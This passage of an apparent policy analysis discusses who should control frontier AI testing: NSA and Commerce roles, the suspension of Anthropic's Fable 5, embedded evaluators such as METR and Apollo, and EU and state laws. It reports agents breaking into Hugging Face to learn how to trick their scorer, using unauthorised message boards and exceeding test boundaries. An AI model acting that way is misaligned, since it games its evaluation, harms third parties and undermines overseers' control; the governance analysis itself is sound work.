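The NSA seems to want a larger part in testing. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was taking a key role in the voluntary programme, though its deputy director did not name the participating companies. The agency has a practical reason to want access to all models, not just the covered ones, since it can't know whether a model passes the threshold until somebody has tested it.

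### Joint testing under Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion document for the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The NSA is to do this through its AI Security Center. The partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, shared threat intelligence, help vetting staff and security research that companies cannot do alone.

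Under the order, testers assess how much damage a model could do, while these partnerships are meant to protect American AI from theft. That includes theft by "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. A red-team exercise under a partnership is closer to a service for the developer than to an inspection, so the company has less reason to fear the result.

But a developer could have to work with CAISI, the order's framework and the AI Security Center at the same time. The memorandum requires agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". If one agency wants a model with safeguards and another wants it without, the developer may have to resolve the conflict itself.

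The memorandum also calls for the NSA and the director of national intelligence to produce standard testing methods, and for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. A range would considerably strengthen the case for putting the agencies in charge. Their own staff would control the network and could stop a test, so they would not depend on the developer to stop an AI agent that had gone beyond the test's limits.

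The memorandum defines a chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control for a lawful purpose. A "willing" company does not enter that chain by joining a partnership. An agency can order its own staff to end an exercise, but it needs a contract or the developer's consent to give the developer's engineers the same order.

The memorandum also bars any company from having the ability to disable an AI system that American forces depend on for their missions, or to change it without the government's approval. This makes sense in a war, when a supplier's objections could leave soldiers without a tool they need. If agencies applied the policy to tests, it would remove a useful safeguard, because the developer's engineers may be the first to see that something is wrong. The policy probably doesn't cover a model that is only being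 tested, but the parties would do well to put that in writing.

The Council on Foreign Relations described the memorandum as bringing testing "in-house", in contrast to the Biden administration's approach of sending frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing. That fairly describes how the military will check the systems it adopts, but it is less accurate for pre-release tests in general, since CAISI has continued to carry them out.

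### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed it could get a frontier model taken off the market without using the voluntary scheme. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of cyber defence partners.

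At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was shutting both models off for everyone to comply. On 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said it had done this because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

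Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It was an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The clearest case of government command over a frontier model therefore came from a civilian department acting on national security grounds, not from the NSA. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. S&P Global (2026) reported from the hearing that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications.

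Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. The first, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a Commerce regulation, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the concern about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

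It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. A customer types a request and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access amounts to handing over the technology, because customers could copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay points out that, under the bureau's rules, potential access alone is not a release of a technology. A customer with employees in Canada went to court on 23 June to have the directive struck down.

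The evidence for the directive is hard to assess. Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It later traced the matter to a report in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market could do the same. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but when asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. What CAISI told Lutnick before he signed the directive is not public.

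The suspension ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also stopped more of the harmless coding requests.

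Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for their tests. The law firm Spencer Fane noted that the specific terms of the company's commitments were undisclosed. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

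A supporter of government command can point out that Commerce acted three days after the launch and got a response the same day. CAISI, as a liaison, could only have made a request. If the model had given criminals a powerful new weapon, three days would have been much better than three months. Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objected to the lack of a transparent process set out in law.

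The episode also shows how a command can go wrong. Lutnick's letter was aimed at foreigners, but American customers lost access too, including people who used the models to defend networks. US government testers, UK AISI and others had already helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, so cooperating before release did not protect the developer afterwards. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) made a similar criticism, that one-off directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

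The suspension has also put pressure on developers to follow the voluntary scheme. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, another developer said it was releasing its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports such a request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. OpenAI might well have agreed anyway, but refusing would have been harder after the letter to Anthropic.

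### When one agency sets the standard and applies it

Under the law firms' reading of the order, the NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models cross it. Critics can object that nobody outside the agency can check whether he treats companies equally. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, warned that the government would have some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice. A company that suspects unfair treatment has no published standard to compare its result with, unlike under the European Union's AI Act, which publishes its risk criteria.

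The agency could also make honest mistakes. If its experts build a benchmark around the attacks they know best, a model that is dangerous in some other way may score below the threshold, and the experts are unlikely to notice what they left out. A separate team applying the standard would be more likely to find the gap.

The security agencies also want to use the models themselves. Memorandum 11 commits them to getting the most advanced ones to national security staff "without delay". An agency that wants to use a model may be reluctant to find a reason to hold it back, or may be happy for rivals abroad to wait longer for it. The two documents of June 2026 make the NSA both a tester and a prospective user of the models.

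Defenders of the NSA reply that nobody can set a classified threshold in public. Hostile states could learn from a published benchmark which attacks American experts consider possible and which they worry about. Developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. Public comments on the threshold would also have limited value if commenters could not see the intelligence behind it.

This is a convincing reason to keep the test questions and the exact threshold secret, but it does not explain why the same official should both set and apply the threshold. CISA, a cleared team at NIST or assessors from research centres could apply it, and a second cleared body could at least review the NSA's decisions afterwards. The government could also publish how many models it had designated and how long each review took without revealing any test questions.

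Defenders might say that a second body would bring back the delays and divided responsibility that a single decision-maker was supposed to remove, but a review after the decision would avoid most of the delay. Defenders might also say that the stakes are low, because a wrongly designated developer loses 30 days at most and can refuse to take part. That argument weakened when Kessler reminded companies what his bureau could do to those that refuse. The case for having someone else review a designation gets stronger as designations become harder to refuse.

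Agency command also raises the question of who answers for a test that goes wrong. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has also led the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates the administration's AI strategy, since October. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (MeriTalk, 2026) quotes him telling developers whose AI products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". Holding the developer responsible is reasonable when it ran the test, but would be much less reasonable if the NSA had chosen the task, asked for a model without safeguards and run it on a government range where the developer could not stop it.

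## The case for independent evaluators with their own reporting line

A developer makes money when its model passes a test, and an agency that designed the test has an incentive to believe it measures the right thing. Supporters of independent evaluation therefore argue that neither should judge the result. The developer would still control its model and the government would still control its secrets, but an outside body would decide what the test showed and report that to people outside both organisations.

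Test results leave a lot of room for interpretation, so it matters who judges them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative about anything beyond the settings of the test. Suppose an agent tries to cheat in three runs out of a thousand. A developer that wants to launch next week may attribute this to chance, and an agency that wants to use the model may readily agree. An evaluator with no stake in the launch is more likely to examine the three runs carefully.

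Outside evaluators can also compare companies. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Government institutes can compare companies too, but CAISI no longer publishes its reports.

Evaluators can do this without commanding the test. Of the seven decisions, they need a say in the scope, enough access to check the developer's claims, and control over what they publish. Someone else can decide whether to release the model. In Bovens's terms, evaluators give the forum facts that it would otherwise have to get from the developer, but they are not the forum themselves.

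### Amodei's proposal and OpenAI's promise

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" for the industry to slow the rate at which AI models improve. His first step was for developers to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said the evaluators would be able to observe training, speak to employees and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. An outsider who gets a finished model for ten days can see that it lies, but an embedded evaluator may also find out which part of the training taught it to lie.

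In a June essay, Amodei had gone further, calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block dangerous models, The Decoder reported. A company can bring in evaluators before a law requires it, but it can also remove them.

The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Altman used the phrase "employee-like access". Amodei had said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

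Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was for company employees to watch them work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. But Reuters had also seen a contract that can stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

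### What the two companies have put in place

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had moved into its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes their access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to treat them as colleagues. They cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the architecture of the models. METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto, but it can require METR to black out passages in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the company has cut too much, it can complain publicly without revealing their contents.

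Few other evaluators have such good terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. If outsiders review a Claude model and publish nothing critical, readers therefore need to know which tier the reviewers were in.

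OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research and two research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. METR will look at OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
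|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Its own analyses, apart from passages in categories fixed in advance |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
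| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Selected models, training data and approved staff, for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | A report, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
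| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can freely discuss the work only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen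 the relationships over time.

As thezvi notes, none of the four is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's role at Anthropic does cover that company's practices.

Each company chose its own evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who come to its offices. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and it pays Accenture. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and desks.

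Transluce's published terms do not include a right to stop a test or delay a release, and press accounts of METR's position at Anthropic do not mention one. An embedded evaluator who sees an agent leave its test network would presumably have to find an employee to shut the agent down.

Transluce has something like its own reporting line. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or directly to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can therefore bypass the executives, but only by going to directors of an affiliated body. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. The terms do not provide for any government tester to see that version, so CAISI might know no more than the public about a problem Transluce had found in a model CAISI was testing.

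### Six days inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had already shown what outsiders can do with much less access. In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two organisations investigated the agents' behaviour under an agreement with OpenAI, without payment. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the opening of their report, names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The company had originally offered two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and later invited them back twice.

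OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and handed over about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning. The reasoning let the investigators study motives, which a log of network traffic could not have shown. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

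The agreement also excluded the questions of how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were any good. Nearly all the investigators' data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication and did not check its claims. Their work is good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but it does not show that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

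The three investigators could not question the internal model that did most of the attacking, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. The company said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they admitted had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

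OpenAI could redact the report. The investigators stated at the top that, apart from the redactions they noted, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but that is better than having to trust OpenAI. The investigators were free to reach their own conclusions, but OpenAI had a lot of influence over which questions they could ask.

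In October, METR asked for broader terms, proposing that evaluators should ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's new assessment would be narrower than the proposal. METR has also urged developers to keep a log of incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. Having to hand over such a log would make it harder for a company to restrict an investigation to one bad week.

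### Standards for an independent evaluation

Nobody has yet set binding rules on what makes an evaluator independent, but several groups have published terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets out minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement.

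Such disclosure can be detailed. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means, but it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm a statement. In its 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that draws on evidence the public cannot see. It also says that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

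The developers have also published terms. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that the most useful reports state the claim a test was meant to support. It also argued that an agent's performance depends partly on the tools and software around the model, so readers need to know what these were. In September it added that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before a test, and that evaluators should control their findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Anthropic's four requirements, according to Clubic, are expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. By independence it means that the evaluator owns no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally.

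Accenture does not appear to meet that last requirement. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic has described a product from the partnership built around its programming tool, Claude Code. Accenture therefore sells services that are worth more if customers trust Claude. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Their rule would exclude Accenture, however good Faculty's staff are. Anthropic concedes that standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled.

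These standards are better at exposing a weak evaluation than at preventing one. If Transluce reports that OpenAI refused half of its requests, readers will know to trust the results less, but they still won't know what Transluce would have found if OpenAI had granted those requests.

### Research centres assess, agencies decide

None of this helps much with classified tests, which most independent evaluators cannot access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, shares the objection that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set and apply the threshold. For classified tests, it proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres do research for the government under long-term agreements. Liu's examples are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory,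 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

Liu bases the proposal on FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services. There, an assessor tests the security of a service and a federal agency then decides whether to authorise it. For a frontier model, a research centre would run the tests in a secure facility and report the results, and cleared officials would decide whether the model was covered. If the centre's experts thought the benchmark missed a dangerous ability, they could say so before the officials decided. Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive models early.

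The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from AI developers and don't gain or lose from a designation. This addresses the worry about commercial pressure better than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has arranged. The centres also already have the staff, buildings and contracts.

This arrangement does less to limit pressure from the government. Liu sees the centres' existing work with the agencies building the benchmark as an advantage. But the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and a centre that depends on the department for contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA's director that he has set the threshold in the wrong place. An assessor sponsored by the Energy Department, or a rule that Congress receives a copy of each dissent, would reduce the problem. The public would probably still learn less from a research centre than from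 METR, because most of the centre's findings would be classified.

### Dependence on the company under review

The most obvious objection to embedded evaluators is that the developer can end their access. METR is free to criticise Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't have to invite it back. Evaluators who know this may soften a finding without being asked. Working without pay removes only part of the pressure, because evaluators still depend on developers for access to most of what they evaluate.

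The developer can also put pressure on its own staff. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, as CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whoever is right, employees who watched this happen may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward.

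Supporters can reply that breaking with a well-known evaluator would be embarrassing, especially now that both companies have publicly promised independent assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking its programme to the White House Accord. METR's right to protest against redactions also gives it some leverage. These pressures should deter a developer from dropping an evaluator over one bad report. They are less likely to prevent the developer from offering a slightly narrower agreement next time, which few outsiders would notice. A fixed term of several years, with published reasons for any early end, would protect evaluators better than six weeks or four months does.

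Funding is a harder problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. If developers pay evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to please them. Donors can support a few small nonprofits, but probably not a permanent team at every major developer. If all developers paid into a common fund and a separate board used it to hire the evaluators, no company would pay directly for the report on itself.

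### Too few people and too little time

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot read everything a frontier developer produces. Anthropic had compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell thought the comparison worked against the company, because banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can give the bank orders, which METR's team does not. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect.

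A small team of evaluators can't check everything, just as tax inspectors don't audit every return, but it can still be useful if it chooses where to look and the developer can't predict the choice. This works only with broad access, because a developer that approves each model, document and interview in advance knows where the evaluators will look.

Some of the rules that protect independence make the shortage of evaluators worse. If evaluators may not have other business with a developer, most large consulting firms are ineligible. If people embedded at one lab may not work at another at the same time, as the companies have discussed, each lab needs its own team. Classified tests also require clearances. The research centres would help with these problems, but somebody would still have to train more evaluators.

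An embedded team limits the delay because it follows a model through training and has already begun its work when the model is finished. Liu accepts that another assessor between developer and agency adds time, and even a week matters when the order allows at most 30 days of government access. Public reports are slower. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and OpenAI may well release a new model in that time, so evaluators who find something serious need to be able to warn the board, and ideally the government testers, long before they publish.

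### The developer's own duty

An evaluator's presence may also make the developer less careful. Engineers who know that METR will check their work may check it less thoroughly themselves, and executives can tell a regulator that independent experts were present. The evaluation also takes up a month that METR might have spent on a different model.

The risk is greater when the evaluator also helps with operations. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners. It attributed this to the test configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. In such a case, the developer and its partners can blame each other. Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises a similar difficulty because its researchers will help debug training runs. They could hardly give an independent verdict later on a model they had helped fix.

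The remedy is to keep evaluators out of the work they judge. METR can examine Anthropic's test network without approving it, and can report a flaw without being responsible for fixing it. Evaluators who run their own tests are responsible for securing the environments they build, and the contract should say so. The developer would still be responsible for making its model safe, whether or not anyone evaluated it.

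Giving evaluators the authority to stop tests would weaken this separation. An evaluator who could have halted a run and didn't would share some of the blame for what followed, and might come under pressure to approve each step. A narrow right to stop tests would limit these problems. The evaluator could halt an agent that had clearly left its test network, but would have no duty to watch every run and no part in deciding when to restart the test.

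## The case for fixing the roles by law

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and CAISI tests unreleased models because five companies agreed to let it. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* describes the agreements with CAISI as voluntary commitments that the companies can leave at any time. People who want a statute see this as the main weakness of voluntary testing, because a company can drop a promise about access or reporting whenever it wants.

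They also argue that a duty must be written down before anyone can enforce it. Suppose a contractor sees an agent leave its test network on a Friday but doesn't mention it until Monday. If the contract has no reporting rule, the contractor may not have broken any obligation. A statute could specify who must report and by when, and set a fine for failing to do so. In Bovens's terms, it would add the consequences that voluntary testing lacks and a forum that the developer did not choose.

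A law doesn't have to give the government all seven decisions. It could leave the release decision to the developer, for example, and specify only who must report an incident.

### What the European Commission can order

The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, a class that includes frontier models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the Commission's powers as a series of steps. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate the model (Article 92), and require the developer to fix a problem or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than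 €9 billion.

These evaluations differ from the tests that CAISI and UK AISI run before a launch. *Article 92* allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents the office has gathered are insufficient. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", broadly a danger serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The article does not require developers to submit every new model before launch.

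Once the Commission decides to evaluate a model, it can demand more access than most voluntary testers get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the testers do, which UK AISI can only request. A developer that gave the Commission less access than it had ordered would risk a fine, whereas OpenAI got some bad publicity when it gave evaluators less than the "employee-like access" it had promised.

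The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It chooses the experts, for example from a list of applicants or from its scientific panel, and the developer can only object. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, and this leniency may be unavoidable when there are so few qualified evaluators.

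The regulation also comes close to letting the Commission delay a release. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. But it needs a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, so an alarming test result would not be enough by itself.

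This procedure also gives developers more protection than Anthropic had when the US Commerce Department forced it to suspend Fable 5. Before fining a developer, the Commission must present its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written answer and give access to the documents it relied on. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding and reopen the case if the developer breaks them. But the regulation sets no waiting period for interim measures, so an urgent European order could be almost as abrupt as the American one.

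The European rules are much less detailed on how to run a test safely. The regulation requires experts to protect confidential information, but it does not specify who approves the test environment or who may stop a run. The Commission could specify both in the conditions of each access decision. This would be wise because an expert who has the weights could run the model on computers that the developer cannot switch off.

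### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission has started with its milder powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, asking about their safety and security measures and how they train their models. Borak described this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act, so it had not yet used its powers to evaluate a model, restrict one or fine a developer.

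The AI Office may also lack the staff to do much more, and the right to demand a model's weights is of little use without people who can examine them. Before the powers took effect, only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

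### Illinois, California and New York

Several American states have also put duties on developers. Their laws share much of their wording but differ on who must check the developer's work.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, as the first US law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is officially called, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year starting in 2028. It applies to those that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

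The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's transparency rules and its own published safety framework, but does not have to test any models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would disqualify an auditor. The audit report must list the people who worked on it and carry the lead auditor's signature, so it will be easy to find out who approved a bad audit. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but can black out trade secrets and security details, and can also redact the copies it sends to state officials.

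The framework could affect joint tests more than the audit does. A large developer has to describe in it how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the developer doesn't follow its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. If a company wrote that CAISI would test each model for two weeks before launch, Illinois could enforce that promise. A cautious company will probably write something vaguer. It can also change the framework later, as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

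Illinois also bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state officials, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This provision would probably protect an engineer who warned CAISI, but it would not protect one who warned METR. The gap matters because two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October said they lost their jobs over their contacts with outside evaluators.

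California regulates the auditors instead. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". It must also develop procedures for suspending one that has, for example, a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Developers do have one incentive to take part, which is that if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence, although it does not decide the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported.

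California will therefore approve auditors, but using them will be voluntary. Illinois will require audits but won't approve the auditors. A state that required audits and also approved the auditors would have a stronger law than either.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no comparable audit requirement. Under the Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for any harm. That protection is fair if a contractor left a test network open to the internet, but the Act puts no duty on the contractor, so it may do little about Thompson's problem of many hands.

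### No federal or British statute

The state laws do not give CAISI any power over developers, and Congress has not passed a law that does. The Next Web mentions, without naming them, several draft bills that would give the centre permanent authority, make evaluations compulsory and let it set conditions on deployment.

Other federal proposals have been less sweeping or would rely on a different agency. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given CAISI's predecessor a basis in law but had it work on voluntary standards. Congress did not pass it. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing run by the Energy Department in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Congressional Research Service lists two more proposals but does not describe either as a legal basis for CAISI. H.R. 6356, the Artificial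 Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers assessment and security testing.

If Congress gave CAISI permanent standing without the power to compel tests, a president would find it harder to close the centre, but developers could refuse a test as easily as they can now. The executive order of June 2026 did not provide that power, since it ruled out mandatory licensing under its testing scheme.

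Britain has no frontier AI law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out planned legislation, the government promised to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but UK AISI still depends on developers' consent to test their models.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

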